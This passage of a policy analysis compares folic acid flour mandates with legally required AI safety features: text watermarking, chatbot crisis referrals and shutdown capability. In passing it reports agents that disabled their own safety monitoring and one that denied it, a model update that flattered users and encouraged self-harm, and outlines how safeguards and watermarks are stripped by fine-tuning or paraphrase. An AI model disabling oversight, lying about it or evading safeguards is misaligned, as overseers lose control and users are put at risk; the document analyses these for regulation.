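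The latest consultation ran from 13 July to 5 October 2026. Medical Independent's *Reducing the incidence of NTDs in Ireland* reports that a steering group had looked at the cost of giving women free supplements and was due to give the minister a wider strategy by the end of the year. Even if ministers favour a mandate, they would still have to analyse its impact and notify the European Commission, according to an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2024).

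Crowe puts the rate of neural tube defects at 10.5 per 10,000 births in Ireland and 3.6 on average in Europe. This probably exaggerates the gap, since the estimate for Europe cited earlier was 9.6. The lower figure may leave out terminations.

### What a mandate saves

The $508 million a year in direct lifetime care costs that Williams and colleagues estimated for the American mandate corresponds to roughly 903 fewer cases of spina bifida and 423 of anencephaly:

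**903 × $560,000 + 423 × $5,415 = about $508 million**

This calculation assumes that every prevented case would have been a child who was born and needed care. But the registries behind the estimate also counted terminations and stillbirths, which do not lead to a lifetime of medical bills. With the rates from the eleven registries that did not look for prenatal diagnoses, the same calculation gives only about $160 million. However, direct costs leave out the earnings that disabled people and their parents lose.

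The $508 million is also the savings before subtracting the cost of the vitamin. GAIN's worldwide average cost for fortification is 18 cents per person per year, which would come to $54 million for 300 million Americans. The American cost may differ, but it would have to be about three times as high to cancel out even the lower estimate of savings.

Britain forecasts much smaller savings of £20 million for the health service over ten years while preventing 2,000 cases, or £10,000 per case. A ten-year forecast leaves out most of the lifetime cost of a disability, which probably explains much of the difference from the American figure.

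These estimates do not show who pays for fortification. Crowe argues that the Irish state should pay, because 9% of the population already struggles to afford food and people may eat less bread if the price rises.

### Who watches for harm

Governments mostly monitor exposure. The American and British national surveys measure folate and unmetabolised folic acid in blood, and SACN wants the British government to track intakes and blood levels to see whether more people exceed the upper limit. Ireland's steering group has discussed national monitoring of folate intakes, blood levels and neural tube defects.

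Such surveys would show whether intakes had become too high, but not whether anyone had become ill as a result. For B12 deficiency, SACN could cite only limited hospital data from countries with mandates, which showed no sign of increased nerve damage. Cochrane's review of fortified flour found no studies that reported on adverse effects. Hu and colleagues showed one way to fill the gap, by linking blood samples from the American survey to the same people's later medical records. The same method could test the remaining concerns about prostate cancer and about older people with low B12 if it were used with hundreds of thousands of people instead of 1,400.

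Westmark reports that no country has reversed a folic acid mandate. This is weak evidence of safety if few governments look for illness. To change the American rule, the FDA would have to publish a proposal with its scientific reasons, invite comments and then issue a final rule. Westmark expects the agency would want rigorous evidence of harm before starting, and considers that evidence infeasible to produce now that nearly everyone eats the fortified food.

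## Built-in safety features that law requires of AI systems

A folic acid mandate simply requires millers to add the vitamin to flour, while the duties that governments now place on AI providers are newer and more varied. The European Union requires providers to mark what their systems generate, some American states require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and politicians have proposed requiring providers to be able to shut their systems down. The rules on marking are the most detailed, and researchers have already tested the main method of marking text.

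### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers systems that generate audio, images, video or text. Their providers must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect that AI generated or altered it. The method must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (usable across different companies' systems), but only "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art. A provider whose mark often fails can therefore argue that a better one is not yet technically feasible.

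The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December, and Jarovsky (2026) reported the end of that grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Under *Chapter XII* of the Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

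The Act itself exempts two kinds of system, according to *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026): those that help with standard editing without substantially changing the user's text, and those that the law authorizes for fighting crime. The European Commission published guidelines in July 2026 that narrow the duty further. William Fry, a law firm, says they exclude source code, short outputs such as captions, and messages that only machines read. Reed Smith, another law firm, says they also exclude AI-generated translations. The guidelines show how the Commission reads the law but do not change it, so a court could disagree.

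### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) does not specify a marking method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not guarantee that regulators will find a company compliant. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and Delbianco and colleagues explain that they may have to compare their own measures with the Code and answer more questions from the authorities.

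The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 18 November, 266 had signed, but only 103 of them had signed the section for providers. The section for organizations that use AI systems and must label deepfakes and certain published texts had 219 signatories. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many companies are adding marks to AI output.

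Signatories must mark most kinds of file with both metadata, which is a digitally signed note attached to the file, and an imperceptible watermark inside the content. Plain text cannot carry metadata when someone copies and pastes it, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories must watermark text longer than 200 tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model produces text, a word or part of one.

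Providers must also offer a free way to detect their marks. For plain text, they may restrict the detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because detection is less reliable for plain text and could mislead the public. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors interoperable, for example through a common interface that sends a text to each provider's detector. Otherwise, a person who wanted to know whether AI had written a text would have to ask every provider separately.

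The Code requires companies to test whether their marks survive paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attack, but it sets no minimum detection rate. Until the field agrees on common tests, companies may use their own. Regulators can review the results, but two companies could both report success even if one used a much harder test than the other.

### How SynthID-Text marks a passage

Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. SynthID-Text changes how the software makes the random choices that are already part of generating text, and it adds no hidden characters.

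Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). "Grey" and "overcast" would both be sensible next words. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, as it would without a watermark.
2. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens, usually four, and uses the result to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
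3. It draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities. A likely word has a better chance of being drawn, and the same word can be drawn twice.
4. The candidate with the higher score wins and becomes the next token. If the scores are equal, the software picks one at random.
5. To check a passage later, a detector with the same key recalculates the score of every token and takes the average. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average more.

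A larger tournament has several layers. With three layers, for example, eight candidates compete in pairs, the four winners compete in pairs under a new set of scores, and the last two compete under a third set.

The scores depend on the preceding words, so the key may favour "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next. Over many sentences each word appears about as often as it would have without the watermark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that this holds for any single response in the version of SynthID-Text it calls non-distortionary. But if someone asks the same question repeatedly, a fixed key can make the answers more alike.

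### How much text a detector needs

Delbianco and colleagues give formulas for a tournament with one layer. The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model has. Let C be the chance that two draws produce the same token. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, C is 0.5. Half the time the two candidates are the same word, and the winner has a score of 1 with probability ½. The other half of the time they are different words, and at least one of them has a score of 1 with probability ¾. The average score is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.625, which is 0.125 above the average for unmarked text. In general:

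**signal = (1 − C) ÷ 4**

If only one word is possible, C is 1 and there is no signal.

Unmarked text can also score above 0.5 by chance, so the detector needs a threshold. To keep the rate of false alarms at or below a when n tokens are scored, it is enough to set the threshold this far above 0.5:

**threshold = √(ln(1 ÷ a) ÷ 2n)**

With 200 tokens and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is √(4.605 ÷ 400), or 0.107. The signal of 0.125 is just above it.

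Editing weakens the signal quickly, because the score of each token depends on that token and the h tokens before it. If an editor replaces a share d of the tokens at random, only a share (1 − d)^(h+1) of the scores are unaffected:

**signal after editing = (1 − C) ÷ 4 × (1 − d)^(h+1)**

If h is 4 and the editor replaces one token in ten, the signal falls by 41%, from 0.125 to 0.074 (0.125 × 0.9^5). The new value is well below the threshold for 200 tokens. The table shows how much a longer text helps.

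| Tokens scored | Threshold | Unedited text (signal 0.125) | One token in ten replaced (signal 0.074) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.152 | Below | Below |
| 200 | 0.107 | Above | Below |
| 400 | 0.076 | Above | Just below |
| 800 | 0.054 | Above | Above |

These signals are averages, and individual texts vary. At 200 tokens, the detector would find the mark in roughly 70% of the unedited texts and one in six of the edited ones. By the same formulas, about 480 tokens are enough to find the mark in at least 95% of unedited texts, and about 1,380 are enough for edited ones.

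The formula sets the threshold higher than necessary, but the edited text is still below the more precise threshold of 0.082 for 200 tokens. The assumption about word choice matters more. When the model's next word is nearly certain and C is 0.9, the signal is only 0.025, and even an unedited text would need almost 3,700 tokens for its average signal to reach the threshold.

Deployed systems use more layers, which strengthen the watermark, so these figures do not apply to Claude or Gemini. Multiplying the single-layer signal by the number of layers would overstate the total, because each layer leaves less choice for the next. As with a single layer, short, predictable or edited text is harder to identify in larger tournaments.

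### Why a detector should be able to answer "inconclusive"

Delbianco and colleagues also simulated a single-layer watermark with a detector that could report the mark as present, absent or impossible to judge. They set the detector to wrongly report a mark in 1% of unmarked texts and no mark in 10% of marked texts. When one token in ten was replaced, the detector confirmed the mark in 24% of marked texts that were 200 tokens long and 90% of those that were 3,200 tokens long. At 200 tokens, about two-thirds of the results were inconclusive.

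The Code's 200-token rule therefore governs when to add a watermark, but it does not guarantee that a detector will find one. Product reviews, messages and short answers are often about that length, and people are especially likely to argue over who wrote them.

The simulation also showed how a company could badly misjudge its error rates. When the researchers set the detector using unedited text and then replaced 15% of the tokens, it failed to detect the mark in 80% to nearly 100% of marked texts. A company that tested only unedited output from its own model could honestly report a 10% error rate that would not apply to text found online. The simulated words lacked the structure of real language, so the exact percentages are less useful than the finding that detectors need to be tested on edited text.

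### Tests on prose and code

In work from September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 prompts, they generated one watermarked answer and two unmarked ones. The unmarked answers differed only in the seed, the number that starts the random choices, which showed how much answers vary for reasons unrelated to the watermark. The researchers also used 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

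| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose: how often a judge preferred the marked answer | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Code: marked programs that passed their tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code: unmarked programs that passed their tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

The watermark affected prose no more than changing the seed did. Another language model judged the prose, so the result does not directly show what human readers would prefer. Anthropic cites a test in which Google used the watermark for some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Google ran that test itself, but its result is consistent with the first.

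For code, the watermark made no measurable difference on Gemma but lowered the pass rate on Llama by 3.1 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. A programmer might reasonably object to that drop, though it is far less damage than some users feared.

Detection was the weaker part. At 200 tokens, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts found only 39% of the unedited watermarked prose. On code, it did little better than chance. Programs often allow only one correct next token, and most of the samples were short. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. This detector used a simple average of the scores. Google's public software also includes a trained detector, which might do better.

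Nemecek and colleagues treat the failure on code as a legal problem because they believe code falls under the same duty as other output. It is not a legal problem if regulators follow the Commission's guidelines, which exclude source code. The low detection rate for short prose is more serious because the duty mainly covers prose.

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common marked text is. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays of 200 tokens and a watermarked model wrote 100 of them. At the rates above, the detector would flag 39 of those and 9 of the others, so about a fifth of the accusations would be false. If the model wrote only 10 of the essays, the detector would flag about 4 of them and 10 of the others, and most of the accusations would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce false accusations, but the detector would also miss more marked essays.

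### The reaction to Anthropic's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its new models would watermark all the text they generate. Users cannot turn the watermark off, and it applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a lasting way to limit it to Europe. A European law has therefore changed the text that Americans and others receive.

Nemecek and colleagues report that thousands of people joined the online discussion and some cancelled their subscriptions. Critics said that the watermark would damage the output, especially code, and that it secretly identified users. Some called it useless because anyone could remove it, and others complained that it was impossible to avoid. Within a week, a program advertised as able to remove it got more than 10,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

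A watermark in a long passage can survive light edits, but a complete paraphrase or a translation usually removes it. Delbianco and colleagues cite a proof that no watermark can withstand every attacker who has good tools for rewriting text and judging its quality. Watermarks can therefore identify text from people who make little effort to hide its origin, but a determined propagandist can remove them.

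The claim that watermarks make AI writing worse has little support. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected it.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up, translate or format a press release could leave an AI watermark in it. This is likely with a translation, since Claude chooses every word. It is less likely with simple proofreading, because Anthropic says the watermark can attach only to the words Claude changes, and there may be too few of them to detect. A detector cannot tell whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited a person's, so a school or employer would be wrong to treat a positive result as proof of authorship.

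### What outsiders cannot verify

Anyone can easily check one of Anthropic's assurances by inspecting the text for hidden characters and counting the tokens, and Nemecek and colleagues report that it is accurate. Checking most of the others requires information that only the company has.

Nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude's answers with and without the watermark, because the company has not released matching pairs. The tests on Gemma and Llama make its claim about quality plausible, but Anthropic may use different settings. It has not disclosed how strong the mark is or exactly when the software leaves predictable words unmarked. A company has good reason to leave such words unmarked, but doing so too often would leave much of its output without a useful mark.

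The hardest claim to check is that the watermark cannot identify a user. The published method encodes no information about the user, but a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by seeing which key matched. No one could tell from the text alone whether it had done this. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor the key holds any such information, and there is no evidence that this is false. Only an independent audit of the keys could confirm it, and no accredited body exists to do one.

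Nemecek and colleagues propose that companies release matched outputs and disclose their settings, which would cost a company little. They also propose independent audits, a shared test and a common way to query every company's detector. The Code already requires some progress on a common way to query detectors by February 2027.

Access has improved somewhat since their tests. The November version of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some other organizations can apply to use a private preview of the detector. Researchers with access could measure how often the detector misses edited text or flags human writing, but they still could not inspect the keys.

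The same page shows that adding the mark to every model takes time. It lists three kinds of mark: a text watermark for Anthropic's own products, another for cloud partners such as Amazon, and file metadata. Most models had all three, but four older ones had only one. Text from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model chooses words. A company can therefore sign the Code and watermark its newest models while some of its output still has no detectable mark.

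### Crisis referrals by companion chatbots

A watermark mainly helps people who read AI text later, while a crisis referral is meant to protect the person using the system. Companion chatbots hold ongoing, humanlike conversations that can meet a user's social needs, and some users tell them about thoughts of suicide.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a message that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express thoughts of either. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. SB 1119, a 2026 California measure,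 also concerns crisis referrals by companion chatbots.

New York's law took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025, and also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while California lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. These will be the first official counts, but they will be of little use in judging whether the law works. If a company reports 50,000 referrals, its chatbot may have responded to nearly everyone in danger or to one person in ten. A rise the next year could mean that the chatbot had become better at recognizing a crisis, that more users were in distress, or that it was referring more people who did not need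 help.

To check compliance, testers could hold scripted conversations with each chatbot and record how often it makes a referral. The scripts would need to include indirect hints and long conversations as well as plain statements. These tests would show whether the feature worked, but not what users did afterwards. That is difficult to find out because companies hold the conversations and health services hold the medical records, and combining the two would raise serious privacy problems.

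### Shutdown as a proposal

A general legal requirement that AI systems have a built-in shutdown mechanism is still only a proposal. The AI Kill Switch Act dates from July 2026. In California, recommendations under the governor's executive order N-9-26 were due on 16 November.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, as well as the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled.

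A law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would work best for closed models. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can stop answering requests. If it also offers the model through other companies' cloud services, as Anthropic does through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the shutdown has to work there too. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, however, the provider cannot switch off their copies, so the law could do little about them.

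A law would also have to define a successful shutdown. Regulators could require regular drills and measure the time between the order to stop and the last response from any copy of the model. A drill on a small test system would be safer, but it might miss problems that appear only at full scale. Shutting down a widely used model could disrupt hospitals or other essential services. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would pose to critical infrastructure.

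### Federal bills that would override state laws

Congress could remove many of the state requirements. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision, but the idea has reappeared in later federal drafts. The dispute is similar to the one over the FRESH Act and state masa laws.

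In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to draft a law that would override state rules that conflict with the administration's policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the override would need an act of Congress.

The order directed officials not to propose overriding state child safety laws. That exception might protect the parts of SB 243 that apply to minors, but it is less clear whether the exception would protect the referral requirement, which also covers adults. If Congress kept only the rules for children, a company could stop referring suicidal adults, or it could keep one system for everyone because it could not reliably tell users' ages.

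The effect would also depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. A federal referral requirement could extend the protection to every state. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding one, each company would decide whether to provide referrals.

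## How an AI safety feature differs from a chemical in flour

Folic acid is an ingredient, whereas watermarking output or referring a user to crisis support is something an AI system does. That difference affects how a government can write the requirement, check compliance and measure the result. Researchers have mostly studied food and AI separately, so the comparisons below are inferences unless attributed to a source.

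### What carries over

Both kinds of law can work through a small number of producers. The AI Kill Switch Act, the shutdown bill now in a House committee, would cover only systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Few companies can spend that much. A few developers also dominate open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice the combined total of the next eight major developers. Inspecting these few companies would be far easier than inspecting Kenya's 10,000 small and medium-sized maize mills.

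Both also protect people by default, which companies might not do unless the law requires it. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it, according to Nemecek and colleagues. The company worried that people could remove it easily, that it would flag some texts wrongly, and that it would burden non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for writing help. These were serious reasons, but the decision left people without default protection, as voluntary fortification of corn masa flour did.

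The cost per user can be low as well. A watermark uses no extra tokens, so it barely changes the cost of producing a text. If a company with 100 million users spent $10 million a year on developing and testing a safety feature, it would pay 10 cents per user, less than the 18 cents that GAIN gives as the average cost of fortification. But a company with 100,000 users would pay $100 per user for the same work. A mill's main fortification expense is premix, which depends on how much flour it makes, whereas much of the cost of an AI feature is fixed. Small AI companies therefore have a stronger case than small mills for an exemption or a shared tool. Exempting them from crisis referrals would be risky, because a small companion chatbot could still have many vulnerable users.

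### A molecule and a behaviour

Folic acid is the same molecule in every loaf. Baking and long storage destroy some of it, but a laboratory can measure what is left. The effect of an AI feature, by contrast, depends on the content, language and length of what the user writes. Nemecek and colleagues cite tests of watermarks in 11 languages, which found them easier to detect in some languages than in others. A chatbot may recognize a plain statement about suicide but miss an indirect one.

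A change to the model can also affect how it treats vulnerable users. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

A folic acid law can set an amount per 100 grams of flour, but an AI law has to specify how well the feature must work and under what conditions. Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate, issued before release, that lists the content types, lengths, languages and edits for which a watermark has known error rates. A certificate for crisis referrals could state how often the chatbot recognizes a crisis in each language it offers.

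Producers may be tempted to design for any fixed test. A mill that uses poorly absorbed iron powder can pass a test for total iron, and a company could train its chatbot to recognize the phrases inspectors use. Regulators would therefore need to keep some test conversations secret and replace them regularly.

### Who can run the test

An inspector can buy a bag of flour and send it to a laboratory without the mill's help. Many countries lack good laboratories, but they could build them. Detecting a watermark, however, requires the provider's secret key. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the provider would adjust the detector, decide who may use it and settle disputes about its results. A student wrongly accused of using Claude could challenge the finding only with the provider's own tool.

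This control is partly a design choice. Researchers have developed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key, without being able to forge them. A law could favour such designs, though a public detector would also let people test whether they had removed a mark. At a minimum, the law could give regulators and courts access to a detector that the provider doesn't control.

Outsiders can test a crisis referral much more easily, because they need only an account and a set of prepared conversations. They can also study open-weight models closely by running them on their own computers, which made the tests of SynthID-Text on Gemma and Llama possible.

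### How people remove safeguards

Nobody can take the folic acid out of a loaf, and a woman who eats the bread absorbs it whether or not she approves of the policy. Some users of AI systems, however, try to remove or get around safety features. They can reword their requests or edit the output if the model runs on the provider's computers, and they can change the model itself if they have downloaded it.

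Many safety features are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn those programs off. Safeguards inside the model are harder to remove, but people can undo them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards in any model, and people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the cost of removing safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

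Many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but one person can alter a model and share it with everyone else. The size of the largest models offers some protection. They take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

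Companies can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe. Adding raisins to dough doesn't remove the folic acid from the flour, but a company that adapts a chatbot for its customers might weaken the chatbot's response to a suicidal user without noticing. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that benefits from releasing open-weight models, which makes the framework's account of these weaknesses more credible.

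Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data may be the most durable protection. Casper and colleagues report that this can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological threats, although one attempt with an OpenAI open-weight model was ineffective. It works less well for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It would probably do little to protect crisis referrals, which are closer to a tendency than to a body of knowledge, or watermarks, which depend on the software that chooses the words.

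An AI system may be able to interfere with its own safety features, whereas food cannot act on its additives. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened the company's safety monitoring and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

If a law requires testing an open-weight model only as the developer released it, the tests can miss the effects of changes people make later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises evaluators to examine the harm such a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Legislators could also require anyone who offers an altered model to the public to restore the missing feature. New Jersey's masa law similarly covers dough as well as flour. Neither approach would apply to someone who runs an altered copy at home.

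### Chinese open-weight models in American products

By March 2026 Chinese open-weight models had 1.15 billion downloads, up from 97 million a year earlier, compared with 723 million for American ones, according to Lambert and Brand. In February 2026, 70% of new altered versions were based on Chinese models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models altered by one common kind of fine-tuning accounted for 21% of downloads, and that models altered at least twice accounted for 7%.

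Downloads are a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. A company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers, while an automated test can download the same model repeatedly. Lambert and Brand argue that the overall trend is still reliable because other measures of use show the same shift.

Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customized Qwen models, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the developers or had a contract with them, so sales records would not reveal this use, and a free download leaves nothing comparable to a mill's premix records. The House committees also say that a company can rename a model and build it into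 another product without disclosing the model's origin.

These examples show how widely the models have spread, but they are not evidence of harm. Customer support is a different use from companionship, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The committees' Republican chairmen also want to promote American alternatives. Still, a duty on the original developer would be hard to enforce if the developer were a foreign company with no customers or revenue in the country. A duty on the business that offers the product to users would be more practical.

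### Models change within months

The American folic acid rule has applied to flour since 1998. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, Qwen 3 in April 2025 and Qwen 3.5 in February 2026. The models people use change just as quickly. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to models from many companies. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of use among the ten most-used open models there fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later.

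A certificate for one model therefore soon goes out of date. Regulators could require a new test for each major version and shorter checks after smaller updates. Delbianco and colleagues propose that providers also recalibrate watermark detectors after release, because the texts people check may come to differ from those used to set the error rates.

Rapid change in AI models also makes it harder to measure a law's effect. Williams and colleagues could compare American births over more than a decade in which the flour rule stayed the same. A study of chatbot users before and after a law would often be comparing different models too, so any improvement might be due to the new model instead of the required feature.

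Being able to change an AI model quickly helps when something goes wrong. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, but it could not recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Tse and colleagues explain that a correction to an open-weight model helps only if the businesses using the model choose to install the correction.

### Incident reports without a count of use

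A birth-defect registry can calculate a rate by dividing the number of affected pregnancies by the number of births. Most collections of AI incidents have no comparable figure for how much the systems are used. If reported incidents double from 10 to 20 while use triples, the rate of harm has fallen by a third, but someone who sees only the count would think that things had become worse. Changes in press coverage can also distort the count.

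Self-driving cars are a rare exception. California requires companies that test them to report each collision within ten days and their mileage annually. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the official reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded no more than four incidents in any month, while the official reports recorded up to 22. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

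When the researchers used each source to classify the level of risk month by month, the classifications agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch is because the database also included a few incidents outside California and some with Tesla cars under human supervision. Reporting delays could not explain the mismatch, since shifting one series by up to six months produced no significant match.

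Abraham and colleagues used the distance driven to calculate a rate of incidents. Incidents in the database were roughly level from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Chance could easily explain that fall, because even with a good measure of use, a small number of incidents cannot establish whether the rate has changed. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, the researchers had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the main tools on GitHub. That number indicates interest in the tools but not how many deepfakes people made.

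Missing reports are another problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats database counts as a reasonable lower limit for most kinds of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) studied 1,901 incidents and warns that the databases overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, but its products also have a very large number of users, so the count does not show that they are more dangerous.

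Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that someone can report. Public databases also lack the activity logs and system details that investigators need to find causes, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

A reporting law should therefore require companies to disclose what went wrong with a system and how much people use it. It also needs a sensible definition of an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, but it excludes incidents during structured testing. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. The bill might not have covered that breach, even though it happened only days before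 the bill. Birth-defect registries have a similar gap when they leave out terminated pregnancies.

### Which feature is closest to fortification?

The table compares folic acid with the three AI features.

| | Folic acid in flour | Output marking | Crisis referral | Shutdown capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Whenever someone eats the flour | In most long texts | When the system recognizes a crisis | In an emergency |
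| Whom it mainly protects | The eater's future baby | Readers | The user | The public |
| Motive to remove it | Weak | Strong for people hiding their use of AI | Weak for most users | Strong for people misusing a model |
| Who can test it | Any competent laboratory | People with access to the detector | Anyone with an account | The provider, in a drill |
| Outcome to count | Affected pregnancies | Deceptions | Self-harm among users | Disasters |

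Output marking is the AI safety feature that producers apply most like fortification. The provider adds the mark to ordinary output in advance, and its strength can be measured, somewhat like a dose. But the people most likely to deceive others with AI text are also the most likely to remove the mark. A folic acid mandate would work much less well if the women at greatest risk tried to remove the vitamin from their bread.

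Shutdown capability is the safety feature least similar to fortification. In an article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill's sponsor compares it to the FDA ordering contaminated food off the shelves. A recall is a better comparison than fortification because it deals with a product that has already turned out to be dangerous. A provider can carry out a recall if it controls the model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

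The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system offered to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a free open-weight model could be exempt. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. An opinion article in CyberScoop warns that the required controls could create new security weaknesses. Regulators would therefore have to look for harm from the feature itself, as they do with folic acid.

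Of the three features, crisis referral is the closest to fortification overall. It protects users by default, most of them have little reason to remove it, and outsiders can test it. The main difference is that the system must first recognize who is in danger, whereas fortified flour protects a woman without identifying her. Crisis referral also lacks an equivalent of the MRC trial, so its benefit is much less certain than folic acid's.

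### A monitoring chain for crisis referrals

The checks on fortified flour suggest how governments could monitor crisis referrals. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculations work.

To check that a safety feature is present, regulators would first need a list of the companion chatbots on the market and the model versions behind them. They could then open ordinary accounts and send each chatbot a plain statement about suicide, repeating the check after every major update. This is like checking that a mill has a working feeder with premix in it. A published protocol is weaker evidence, because the company might not have put it into every version.

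To measure how well a chatbot recognizes a crisis, clinicians could write several hundred conversations in which the user is in one. If the chatbot gave a referral in 280 of 400 conversations, its recognition rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The test should also include users who are grieving, writing a crime novel or asking about a news story, because a chatbot that referred everyone would get a perfect recognition rate, but users might learn to ignore its messages.

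**Exposure.** The counterpart of effective coverage is the share of all conversations with signs of a crisis in which the user gets a referral:

**coverage = share on chatbots the law covers × share of those on versions with the feature × share the feature recognizes**

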